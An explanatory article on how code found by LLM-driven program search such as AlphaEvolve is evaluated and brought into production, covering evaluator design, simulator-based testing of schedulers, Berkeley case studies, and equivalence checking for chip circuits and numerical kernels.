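# Deploying AI-discovered code in industrial infrastructure: automated evaluators and human sign-off

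## How program search finds code and how that code reaches production

In program search, a computer tries to improve a program by generating many versions, running and scoring each one, and building new versions from those that scored best. In recent systems, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes the new versions. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that Google uses such code in its data centres, hardware and software. Meta uses such code in its advertising systems. Because an automatic test picks the winner from thousands of programs that nobody has read, engineers have to decide what the test establishes and what a person should still check before the program runs on important machines.

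Most of the published detail concerns AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) announced in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper behind the announcement, divides the work into two questions. People answer "What?" by setting the criteria for judging whether one program is better than another, supplying a first program, and adding any background knowledge they have. The system answers "How?" by searching for a program that does better by those criteria. A candidate is a program that the search has proposed but nobody has yet accepted for use. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and returns its score or scores, and people write it or at least approve it.

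### One cycle of the search

Google's tutorial for the commercial version of AlphaEvolve uses the problem of placing 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The search starts from a seed program, which must run but can perform poorly. The tutorial's seed puts one circle in the centre, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in a wider ring. The last circle sits in a corner because the code never moves it from its starting position. Novikov and colleagues accept even cruder seeds, including functions that only return a constant.

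Two comment lines in the seed mark the block that the search may rewrite, and everything outside them stays as the person wrote it. In the tutorial, the block contains the functions that place and size the circles. The overlap checks and the scoring are outside it, so no candidate can raise its score by rewriting them, though a candidate could still get an undeserved score in other ways.

Next the system assembles a prompt for the language model. The prompt contains the current program (the parent), some earlier candidates as inspiration, their scores, and instructions on how to propose a change. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers. The model replies with edits, each specifying a passage in the parent and its replacement. If the program is very short, the model can rewrite all of it instead. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to produce a new candidate.

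The evaluator then runs that candidate. In the circle problem, a valid packing scores the sum of its radii, and early candidates typically land between 0.8 and 1.0. If circles overlap, the packing scores minus infinity, and the evaluator returns a line of text describing the fault, which the system includes in later prompts. The system stores the candidate and its scores in a database, then draws the next parent from that database to start another cycle. Many cycles run in parallel, so the models keep writing while the evaluators work through earlier candidates.

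If the search always drew the best program, it would soon get stuck on variations of one idea. Novikov and colleagues describe their selection method only briefly, as a combination of two older ones. The first, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each of several kinds. The second lets separate populations, or "islands", develop independently. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, periodically emptied the worst half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a strong program from a surviving island.

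Novikov and colleagues tested whether repeated requests to a language model could match the full system without evolutionary search. They gave the model the same initial program every time and compared results on two problems, finding faster procedures for multiplying matrices and packing spheres around a central sphere. The full system did significantly better on both. The comparison is weak evidence about schedulers or compilers, because each curve averages three runs and both problems come from mathematics.

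### The evaluator as a function

Novikov and colleagues treat the evaluator as a function *h* that takes a program and returns a set of numbers. For a program *p* and *k* different measurements:

*h*(*p*) = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ)

By convention, larger numbers are better, so a quantity to be minimized, such as delay, gets a minus sign. In mathematics, *h* can be a few lines long. In a search for the largest network with some property, for example, *h* runs the candidate, checks that the resulting network has the property, and returns the network's size. In engineering, *h* may have to train and test an entire machine-learning model. The search selects candidates only by these numbers. If *h* measures speed but not memory, a candidate that runs slightly faster on twice the memory counts as progress, even if the team cares about memory.

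Evaluation can take a lot of compute. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use on the order of 100 compute-hours on one candidate, which would come to several hundred thousand compute-hours for a few thousand candidates. To reduce this total, they use a cascade of increasingly difficult tests. A new program first runs at small scale, where outright faults show up with little compute, and it moves to each harder set of cases only after doing well enough on all the earlier ones.

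Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* gives a more prescriptive version of the same idea for the commercial product, with three gates. Validation checks syntax and security without running the candidate's core logic. Verification then runs functional tests in an isolated environment. The evaluator measures whatever the team wants to improve, such as speed or memory use, only after those two gates. A candidate that fails validation receives a very large flat penalty (−10¹² in the example) and skips the resource-intensive tests.

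Google Cloud gives two seemingly conflicting recommendations for scoring candidates that are partly wrong. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as a score of 0.8 for passing four tests out of five, because a near miss gives the search a direction in which to improve. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends making correctness a hard gate, with a failure score for any wrong candidate regardless of its speed. The two are compatible if partial credit only ranks faulty candidates against each other and every correct candidate outranks them all. If an evaluator simply adds test results and speed together, a fast, slightly wrong program can rank first. A candidate's top rank therefore means little unless one knows how the evaluator combines the two.

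Teams often have several goals. They can combine the scores into a weighted sum, or return them separately and let the system keep a Pareto frontier, which is the set of candidates for which no other candidate scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Google Cloud suggests three to five scores at most. With more, nearly every program is unbeaten on some score and the search loses direction. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* advises beginners to start with one. Novikov and colleagues found, though, that extra scores often improved results on the single score they cared about. They speculate that programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples.

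Some desirable qualities have no obvious formula. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program's simplicity, which matters because someone may later have to read the winning program. They have a language model grade the quality in a separate call, and either add the grade to the scores or discard programs that fall short. They tested some of AlphaEvolve's components individually, but not this one. Google Cloud, however, advises customers not to use a language model's raw grades as the live score, because such grades are slow, noisy and easy to exploit. It proposes that an expert compare pairs of outputs and pick the better of each, and that the team fit a statistical formula to those choices. The formula then does the scoring, so the same candidate always gets the same result.

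### From FunSearch to a cloud service

Programmers have used mutation and selection to evolve programs for decades, a method called genetic programming. Older systems mutated code with handwritten rules, which are hard to design well. Newer systems use language models to mutate the code instead. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a system for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to evaluate. A person wrote the skeleton of an algorithm, and the search rewrote one function inside it, typically the one that decides what to pick next. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any known before. It also found new heuristics (short rules that quickly give good but not necessarily optimal decisions) for packing items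 into bins as they arrive, a problem closely related to assigning jobs to computers.

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the search changes | one function, up to 10–20 lines | an entire file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
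| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands suffice |
| Scores | one | several |

These are the developers' own figures for typical use, not results from testing both systems on the same problem. Still, they help explain why the industrial applications came with the later system. FunSearch usually had 150 evaluators, which would have needed about three months to test a million candidates at the full 20 minutes each, so in practice the tests had to be quick. A search that needs only thousands of candidates can afford a long simulation or a run on real hardware for each promising one. But the later system's programs are longer, and several hundred lines are much harder for an engineer to review than twenty. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes larger AlphaEvolve runs, which last several days and produce many tens of thousands of programs,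 often thousands of lines long.

Google put AlphaEvolve into private preview for cloud customers in December 2025 and opened it to all of them on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). AlphaEvolve requires a seed program with the changeable parts marked and a deterministic evaluator, which always gives the same candidate the same score (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The evaluator runs on the customer's side, and the customer designs and implements it. Google supplies the language models, the program database and the component that builds prompts (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*).

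This arrangement lets a company keep the evaluator and its test data in-house, but Google's own tutorial run begins by uploading the seed program, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* states that the service logs the full source code of every generated candidate. InfoQ's trade-press account, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), is therefore only partly right to present the arrangement as useful to companies with code they cannot share.

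One experiment can run to 100,000 candidates over seven days, with up to 30 in progress at a time. The dated changes since July are to the default language model, which writes candidates when the customer does not choose another. The default was Gemini 3.5 Flash at launch and has been Gemini 3.8 Flash for experiments created since 29 September 2026. Google has scheduled Gemini 4 Argon as the default from 26 October. Existing experiments keep the model they started with. A team can easily overlook the switch when it creates a new experiment, and an evaluator it debugged on one model's candidates may then receive rather different ones.

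Customers report large gains. Klarna, a payments company, says it explored nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines. InfoQ points out that every performance figure in the announcement comes from Google or a customer Google quotes, not from an independent benchmark.

### Why a machine has to do the grading

A person who spent fifteen minutes on each of Klarna's 6,000 candidates would need 1,500 hours, most of a working year. The search would stall in the meantime, because each new round of candidates depends on the scores of earlier ones. Google Cloud therefore rules out any target that a person must judge by hand, and it lists four ways to score candidates automatically. The evaluator can calculate the score from the candidate's output, as with the length of a warehouse route. It can time the candidate on the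 hardware where the code will run. It can run the candidate under recorded or simulated conditions. For a forecasting model, it can test predictions on data not used to fit the model.

Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover tasks that need manual experiments. It also does not cover much everyday software. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who observes that most production code is business logic with unclear criteria for success. Nobody can write *h* for a goal that the organisation has not settled. Tasks that can only be graded pass or fail are also a poor fit, because thousands of failing candidates tie and the search has no way to identify the ones that came close.

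Users may not know at the outset what they want to measure, even when a numerical measure is available. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months and kept revising their goals as results came in. The same researchers had earlier observed in-house experts at Google who started with a clear objective, such as fitting as many spheres as possible around another sphere, but noticed unstated constraints only when a candidate violated them. The interface therefore includes a trial stage, in which users run the seed and the evaluator before committing to a search that may last days. An AI assistant drafts both, and internal tests showed that its first drafts were not always correct. This is Google DeepMind's research on its own tool, with users whose problems are unusually well defined. A logistics department with four competing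 goals is unlikely to have an easier time, so the "What?" in the white paper's division of labour will probably need several revisions.

### From the best candidate to production

A search ends with a top-ranked candidate. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe using AlphaEvolve in four steps (define, measure, optimize, apply), and in the last, the customer deploys the result "directly into your production workloads". Google also supplies add-ons that let a coding assistant set up the experiment, run it and help integrate the best result into the customer's code. According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, these add-ons work only with Python and on one place in the code at a time. In the same July announcement, Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, a customer that makes tools for programmers, says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

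What follows is the path that a careful software team would generally take. Google has not documented it as its procedure for AlphaEvolve.

The team first runs the winning program on held-out cases, which played no part in the search, to learn whether its advantage carries over. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends this check after the experiment ends. The check stops working if the team uses the held-out cases to choose between programs, for example by trying twenty finalists on them and keeping the best.

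Next, in code review, an engineer reads the proposed change and comments on it before the team merges it into the shared code. A named person then signs off, which means deciding that the change may be released and taking responsibility for that decision. The same engineer may do both, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the code may still lack the authority to release it.

In a staged rollout, the team releases the change to a small part of the system and expands the release as long as measurements stay good. Monitoring means continuing to measure the live system afterwards, so that the team can revert (undo) the change if the measurements turn bad.

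For the rule that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, Novikov and colleagues' white paper reports a test on unseen data, a rollout to the entire fleet and measurements after deployment. It does not mention who reviewed the rule, who signed it off or whether it was released in stages. The paper is about the search and spends only a few sentences on the release, so Google may well have done all of this without the paper mentioning it.

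## Testing against simulated workloads: data centres and storage

Running thousands of untested scheduling rules on a working data centre would be too risky, so the search tests them in simulation. A simulator-based evaluator is a program that imitates the system, replays recorded or modelled demand through it, uses the candidate to make each decision and scores the outcome. For a scheduler, the evaluator might load a list of machines with their free processors and memory, then present jobs in their original order of arrival. It places each job on the machine the candidate selects and subtracts the resources the job uses from that machine's free total. When a job ends, its resources become free again. The final score could be the amount of capacity that no job could use.

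The recording contains the jobs but not what would have happened to them under a different rule. The simulator has to calculate that from its own model of the data centre, so a candidate's score also depends on the model.

### Borg and stranded capacity

Borg assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. Each job requests some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of one but still has plenty of the other, new jobs can't use what is left, which Novikov and colleagues call stranded.

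Suppose a job needs 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 32 GB free, and machine B has 16 processors and 32 GB free. On A, the job takes every free processor and strands 16 GB of memory, which no other job can use without a processor. B is the better choice because it still has 8 processors and 16 GB free for another job.

Borg has to keep making such choices without knowing which jobs will come next. Novikov and colleagues treat this as a packing problem in which machines are bins with two capacities and jobs are items with two sizes. A heuristic gives each possible machine a priority score, and Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives.

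AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic that Google was already using and found a replacement a few lines long. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. Then:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The first two terms favour machines with a lot of free capacity. The last two add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so they penalize a machine on which the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. For machine A, *c* is 1 and *m* is 0.5, which gives −(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = −4. For machine B, both are 0.5, which gives −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3, so the rule picks B.

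A second, identical job then arrives. Machine B has exactly 8 processors and 16 GB left, so the job would fit perfectly and strand nothing. But *c* and *m* are now both 1 for B, and its score drops to −4, the same as A's, even though placing the job on A would strand 16 GB. Something else in Borg has to break the tie, so the rule doesn't pack perfectly even with two machines. It could still beat the old rule over millions of jobs, because the search fitted it to Google's mix of jobs and machines, but nobody could establish that by reading the formula.

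Reading the published code also shows that it calls *c* and *m* "residuals", although they measure what the job takes, not what it leaves. The code divides by both, so a job that requested no memory would cause a division by zero unless Borg excludes such jobs elsewhere, which it may well do.

Google scored candidates in a simulator of its data centres, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity from across the fleet. It then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. The rule beat the existing one, and Google deployed it across the whole fleet. According to Novikov and colleagues, measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

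Searching on old data, testing on newer data and then measuring the live system is a sensible order. Still, it seems much safer to believe that the rule helps than that it helps by exactly 0.7%. That figure is hard to assess from outside because Google gives no measurement period, margin of error or description of the comparison. Google also doesn't give the simulator's own estimate, so readers can't compare it with the live result. Once a rule runs everywhere, no machines are left on the old rule for comparison, and a before-and-after comparison mixes the rule's effect with any change in the jobs. A live trial on part of the fleet would avoid this problem, if Google ran one.

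The design also limits how much damage a bad rule could do. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, which is why Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it. Performance isn't guaranteed in the same way, because the rule's only inputs are the job's two requests and the machine's two free amounts. It can't account for two jobs on the same machine competing for the network, for example.

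### Why Google preferred readable code

Google could have used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to make the decisions. Novikov and colleagues chose the evolved code because it performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, though they publish no figures for the performance comparison. If Borg puts a job somewhere odd, an engineer can work out the formula's score by hand, as above, and find the term responsible. Doing the same for a neural network with thousands of weights might take days and still not give a clear answer.

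Google does use learned models in Borg, though. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes one that has run in Google's data centres since early 2024 and did not come from program search. The model repeatedly predicts how much longer each virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others) will keep running. An algorithm called NILAS adds these predictions to Borg's existing scoring function and tries to group virtual machines that will finish at about the same time, so that whole physical machines become empty.

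The engineers worried mainly about a circular dependency. Prediction servers would have run on machines that Borg manages, so a failure in the predictions could have spread to the scheduler that the servers needed in order to recover. The engineers avoided this by compiling the model into the scheduler, where a typical prediction takes 9 microseconds. Google therefore allows learned components even though it prefers readable code. Here the model makes one kind of prediction, and the scoring function around it still does the ranking.

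Worah and Maas are also clearer than the white paper about where their numbers come from. In production pilots and fleet-wide rollouts, NILAS increased the share of empty machines by between 2.3 and 9.2 percentage points, and they estimate that one point is typically worth 1% of a cluster's capacity. The gains for two newer algorithms come only from simulation, where one added about 0.4 points and the other reduced moves of running virtual machines by 4.5%. These are still Google's own figures. The range for NILAS shows that the same change can be four times as useful in one place as in another, and a fleet-wide average like Borg's 0.7% doesn't show any such variation.

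### Public case studies from Berkeley

Google's simulator is private, so the best source for a closer look at program search with simulators is *Barbarians at the Gate*, in which Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the method on 11 computer-systems problems at UC Berkeley. They mainly used OpenEvolve, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaEvolve's main ideas. Each search in their summary took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the researchers' time to set up the problem and the evaluator, which was typically a few hours to a few days. Two months later, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three search systems on ten problems, most of them from the first paper.

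One problem concerns spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but that the provider can take back at any time. A job has to finish by a deadline, and setting up a new machine after each interruption takes time. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, checks whether the job is keeping up with the steady rate needed to just meet the deadline. If the job is behind, the policy takes any available spot machine, even one that will disappear before the job gets much done. The evolved policy keeps a record of recent availability and waits when spot machines look unreliable and there is time to spare. The evaluator was the simulator from the paper that introduced Uniform Progress. It replayed traces, which are recordings of when spot machines were available, and rejected any policy that missed a deadline.

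The table gives the results from the case studies, with the follow-up's results in the last column.

| Problem | Baseline | Test workload | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot machines in one region | Uniform Progress (published 2024) | availability traces | 7% more savings on average, 16.7% at best | 6% on average, 35% at best |
| Spot machines in several regions | the team's own extension of Uniform Progress | 106 traces | 26% savings | 17% savings |
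| Spreading parts of a language model ("experts") over chips | an AI company's unpublished routine, about 19.5 ms | load changes from two datasets | 3.7 ms, same balance | 1.5 ms, same balance |
| Reordering tables so that a language model can reuse earlier work | a published greedy method | five datasets | about 3 times faster, similar reuse | about 3 times faster, similar reuse |
| Ordering a known batch of database transactions | Shortest Makespan First (published 2024) | five benchmarks, 500 transactions each | 34% shorter schedule | 34% shorter schedule |
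| Copying data between clouds | a published 2024 method | ten network layouts in October | equal cost | no improvement |

Some of these figures are reported inconsistently. For spot machines in several regions, Cheng and colleagues give the gain as 26%, "roughly 30%" and 48% in different parts of the October paper. The speed-up for spreading experts is fivefold in the text and twofold in the summary table. The follow-up has similar inconsistencies. They may be left over from earlier drafts or experiments, and the figures above are the ones that come with a described baseline. The gain also depends a lot on that baseline. There was no published policy for several regions, so the team wrote a simple one that tried the regions in turn. The gain over it was much larger than the 6% or 7% gain over Uniform Progress, a policy from an award-winning paper.

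The 7% may also have been measured partly on traces used in the search. The search received feedback from 30% of the traces, and the team reports results on "the full evaluation set", which seems to include that 30%.

The December paper shows that results can depend heavily on the particular run. For spot machines in one region, Cheng and colleagues paired each of the three search systems with two language models and ran every combination three times, for 100 iterations each. Four of the six combinations produced policies that cost more, on average, than the human-designed one. These included both OpenEvolve combinations, although OpenEvolve had produced the 7% gain in October, with 400 iterations and a different mix of models. The 6% in the table comes from the best of the six combinations. Picking the best of many results tends to exaggerate a gain, and a company that runs one search can't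 assume it will do as well.

From this experience, Cheng and colleagues conclude that a search is only as good as its evaluator. They recommend a simulator built for the particular problem. It should model only the behaviour that matters, and engineers should adjust it until its measurements match the real system's. The test workloads should be varied and include unusual cases. In one experiment, spot policies evolved on too narrow a set of traces did worse on traces outside it. They also advise scoring several qualities at once and adding tests designed to break candidates. For speed, they suggest starting with a rough cost model, moving to increasingly detailed simulators, and finishing on the real system. Each stage is closer to the real system than the last, whereas AlphaEvolve's cascade uses harder test cases at each stage.

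The researchers couldn't settle by experiment how to weigh one goal against another. In the experts problem, they struggled to decide how much an even load mattered compared with a fast routine, and they weighted the two equally. In the table-reordering problem, the October score weighted reuse and speed equally, but the formula printed in December gives 95% of the weight to reuse and 5% to speed.

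### What a simulator leaves out

Every simulator leaves out some details, but an omission can change the ranking of candidates only if it affects them differently. For example, a simulator that ignores network congestion might predict a delay of 100 milliseconds for design X and 110 for design Y. If congestion adds 20 milliseconds to both, X is still faster. If it adds 20 to X and only 5 to Y, then Y is faster, at 115 milliseconds compared with 120.

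Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, built a set of tests around this distinction. They list omissions that the makers of well-known simulators document. For example, one of the network models in ASTRA-sim 2.0 leaves out congestion, and FireSim does not model the timing of storage. For their own tests, the researchers added one flaw at a time to a simulator of a language-model service. They looked for pairs of workloads where the same flaw and the same candidate designs led to the same recommendation, but the original simulator gave that recommendation for only one of the two workloads. They found 29 such pairs, so a simulator can be good enough for a decision about one workload and misleading about another.

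They then asked thirteen language models to choose the best design. About a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the flaw still picked the wrong design. Some models kept a recommendation that the flaw had made invalid, and others abandoned one that was still right. The experiment covers only one kind of system, and the "right" answers come from the unaltered simulator, not real machines. Still, it's a good reason not to assume that a list of a simulator's known limitations settles which candidate to use.

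A replay also omits new kinds of demand, because it contains only the kinds of jobs that people submitted during the recording. Borg's rule suits the mix of processor and memory requests in Google's snapshots. If new services needed much more memory per processor, the rule might no longer balance the two well, and its score on the old snapshots would not reflect the change.

Simulated workloads can also leave out rare failures. For example, a power fault might take out a row of machines, and all their jobs would need new places within a minute. Snapshots from ordinary weeks don't include such an event, so two rules that would handle it very differently can get the same score. Engineers can add rare events by hand, but they have to think of them first and guess how often they happen.

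People may also change their behaviour in response to a new rule. The spot-machine traces record when machines were available while customers followed their old policies. One customer switching to the evolved policy would barely affect the market, but if thousands switch, they may all wait for the same stable periods and move to the same cheap regions, and availability would then no longer match the traces. Similarly, if a company's new scheduler starts large jobs sooner, teams may submit more of them. An ordinary replay can't show this because it holds the requests fixed.

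A search may make all these problems worse. Hwang and colleagues suggest it could come to favour designs that exploit the simulator's limitations, but they did not test this.

### What later data and live measurement can add

A held-out test partly addresses the worry about changing demand, to an extent that depends on where its cases come from. If the team sets aside a random sample from the same weeks, the test shows whether the candidate has just fitted the jobs it saw. Testing on a later period is more demanding because the mix of jobs has had time to change. Google appears to have done this when it tested on recent Borg workloads, although Novikov and colleagues don't give the dates of either dataset.

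The length of the replayed period also matters. Worah and Maas report that 88% of virtual machines live for less than an hour but use only 2% of the resources, while those that run for more than 30 days are a negligible fraction of the machines but use 18%. A one-week replay might contain millions of short-lived machines, but it would not cover the full life of any machine that runs for more than 30 days. A team that counted only the number of test cases would miss this gap.

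Held-out data can't reveal an error in the simulator if the same simulator is used for both the search and the final test. If the simulator doesn't model congestion, for example, a candidate can pass both because of that omission.

Live measurement avoids this problem because real machines do the work and real users respond. It needs a fair comparison, such as running the old and new rules at the same time on similar parts of the fleet. It also covers only the period measured. A quiet month provides little evidence about how a rule would perform in a major power failure, and users may take longer than a month to adjust. For a rule that will stay in use for years, a team would do well to repeat the comparison whenever the workload changes substantially. Novikov and colleagues write that Borg's rule "continuously recovers" capacity, but they report one average and no figures over time.

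### Google's claims of May 2026

In a May 2026 update on AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues reported four more results in areas where simulated or recorded workloads are a natural test. They do not explicitly say that any of the four is in production. They write that AlphaEvolve itself has become "a core component of our infrastructure", but that refers to Google's use of the tool and doesn't establish that each program it found is in use.

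| Area | Reported result | What Google states about use |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in Spanner, Google's distributed database | 20% less write amplification | that it improved Spanner's efficiency; the closest to a claim of production use |
| Cache replacement | better policies in two days instead of months | reported only as a result |
| Compiler strategies | software takes up nearly 9% less storage | reported only as a result |
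| Power-flow model | finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | reported only as a result |

The Spanner result concerns a storage method called a log-structured merge tree. The database writes new data in sorted batches and later merges them, a process called compaction. Each merge writes old data again. Write amplification is the amount written to storage divided by the amount in the original request. If storing 1 GB leads to 10 GB of writing, write amplification is 10, and a 20% reduction brings it to 8. A heuristic determines which batches to merge and when. Merging less often reduces writing but can slow reading, because the database has more batches to search. The update gives no figures for reading speed, so it isn't clear whether the 20% reduction made reading slower. It also doesn't identify the workload behind the figure.

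A cache stores recently used data for quick access, and a replacement policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. Engineers can test a policy by replaying recorded requests and counting how often the requested data is still in the cache. For this result, Google compares only the time taken to find the policies, which was two days versus months of human effort. It doesn't report how much better the new policies are.

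Google's wording is weakest for compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. It says AlphaEvolve "provided insights" for new strategies, so engineers may have written the final versions. Google doesn't identify the software that shrank by nearly 9%, or say whether it runs slower.

The fourth result concerns electricity grids, where the task is to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading lines or breaking voltage limits. A neural network proposes solutions, which are feasible if they respect all the limits. The share of feasible solutions rose from 14% to over 88%, but a feasible solution is not necessarily cheap, and nearly one in eight proposals could still break a limit and need correction by other methods. Google does not name any grid operator that uses the model.

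All four figures come from Google. The update quotes outside scientists and customers on other uses of AlphaEvolve, but includes no outside confirmation of these figures. Spanner's customers can't easily check the 20% either, because the merging happens on Google's own machines.

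## Proving equivalence and measuring speed: chips and kernels

A new circuit or kernel is usually supposed to do the same job as the existing one, but more efficiently. A kernel is a small, heavily used routine that runs on an accelerator chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Because the existing version gives the right answer for any input, an evaluator can run both and compare their outputs. A new scheduling rule, by contrast, is supposed to make different decisions from the old one, so engineers can only judge it by its results.

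Engineers call two programs or circuits functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every permitted input. Showing that they gave the same output on a set of tests supports a much weaker claim. Whether the new code is faster on the measured inputs is a separate question, because wrong code can be very fast.

### How far testing reaches

Testing every possible input can prove equivalence for a very small circuit. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, which a computer running a billion tests a second can check in under a tenth of a millisecond. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take about 585 years at the same rate. Exhaustive testing is far less feasible for kernels, because a single 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of 16-bit numbers contains 16 million bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible inputs.

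Teams therefore test a sample, often a random one. If a million random inputs all pass, the team can be about 95% confident that the new code fails on fewer than 3 in a million inputs of that kind. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Even within it, a kernel that runs a trillion times a day could fail nearly three million times daily.

Random tests also tend to miss faults that affect only a few inputs. If two circuits give different outputs for exactly one pair of 32-bit inputs, a billion random tests have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of hitting it. Engineers can improve their odds by adding inputs that often trigger faults, such as zero, the largest possible value, or a matrix whose size doesn't divide evenly into blocks.

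### How equivalence checking avoids trying every input

Formal equivalence checking can prove that two circuits always produce the same outputs, instead of testing them on a sample of inputs. A tool connects both circuits to the same inputs, compares each pair of outputs, and uses a solver to search for an input that makes any pair differ. If the solver finds one, engineers have a concrete example of the fault. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

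The solver saves time by reasoning about many inputs at once. Suppose the old circuit computes "(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and not *b*)", and the new one just outputs *a*. When *a* is 1, either *b* or "not *b*" is also 1, so the old circuit outputs 1. When *a* is 0, it outputs 0. The two circuits therefore always agree. Even if *b* depends on 63 other input bits, these two cases cover all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. In a real circuit, the solver tries a value for one bit and works out what follows. Each contradiction it reaches rules out a whole group of inputs.

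The equivalence check doesn't always finish. Multipliers are notoriously hard to verify, especially when the two versions have very different structures, and the solver can run out of time without an answer. A small edit to an existing circuit is usually much easier, because the tool can match up the unchanged parts and work mainly on the rest.

A proof also depends on which inputs the engineers permit. Suppose a circuit adds four 8-bit numbers. The total is at most 1,020, which fits in 10 bits, so if the designer allowed 12, the top two are always zero and a rewrite can safely remove them. If someone later feeds the circuit 9-bit numbers, the total can reach 2,044, which needs 11 bits. The rewritten circuit would then sometimes give wrong totals where the original would not, even though the proof contained no mistake.

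### The change to Google's TPU

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve an arithmetic circuit from the matrix multiplication unit of Google's own accelerator chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The circuit was written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and engineers had already optimized it heavily. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it did. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

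TPU designers validated the rewrite for correctness, and Google integrated it into a TPU that was still upcoming in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues write that any proposal must pass "robust verification methods", but don't name them. The methods may well have included formal equivalence checking, which suits a small edit like this one. No proof or test report has been published.

The gain is even less clear, because synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into logic gates, independently found the same improvement later in the design process. The finished chip might therefore have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. The tools' finding is mildly reassuring about correctness, since they are supposed to remove only logic that doesn't affect the output. Novikov and colleagues present the benefit as finding the improvement earlier, in code that engineers read, and give no figures for area or power.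 Because the rewrite was simple, the designers also didn't have to approve a circuit that they found counterintuitive, which would have been harder.

### Why most kernels match only within a tolerance

The circuit examples above use whole numbers, so "the same output" means the same bits. Most machine-learning kernels use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of the calculation can change the answer. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But if the kernel adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,048 + 2 = 2,050.

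Neither order is a bug. Many optimizations change the order of additions, because a kernel can go faster by splitting a long sum into parts and working on them at the same time. An evaluator that insisted on identical bits would reject many good candidates, so most accept a small difference. A common rule, used by the test function `torch.allclose` in the machine-learning library PyTorch, accepts a new value if

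|new − old| ≤ *a* + *r* × |old|

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* a relative one.

In one of Meta's kernel tests, discussed below, *a* is 0.0001 and *r* is 0.0005. If the old kernel gives 2, the new one can be off by 0.0011, or about 0.05%. If the old kernel gives 0.0001, the new one can give 0 and still pass. That's probably harmless if the next step adds the result to much larger numbers, but it could matter if it divides by the result. Someone who knows how the results will be used has to choose the tolerance, because a very tight one rejects good kernels and a loose one can let real faults through.

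Differences within tolerance can add up over successive replacements. If version B is just within tolerance of version A, and C is just within tolerance of B, C may be too far from A. A team that replaces a kernel several times should compare each new version with the original, or with a slower, more precise calculation.

### The matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini

When Google optimized a kernel used to train its Gemini models, it avoided most of these problems by leaving the kernel's mathematics unchanged. The kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and the search evolved only the heuristic that picks the tile size for each matrix shape. Tiles must fit in the chip's fast memory, but tiles that are too small make the chip spend more of its time moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip and the compiler, among other things.

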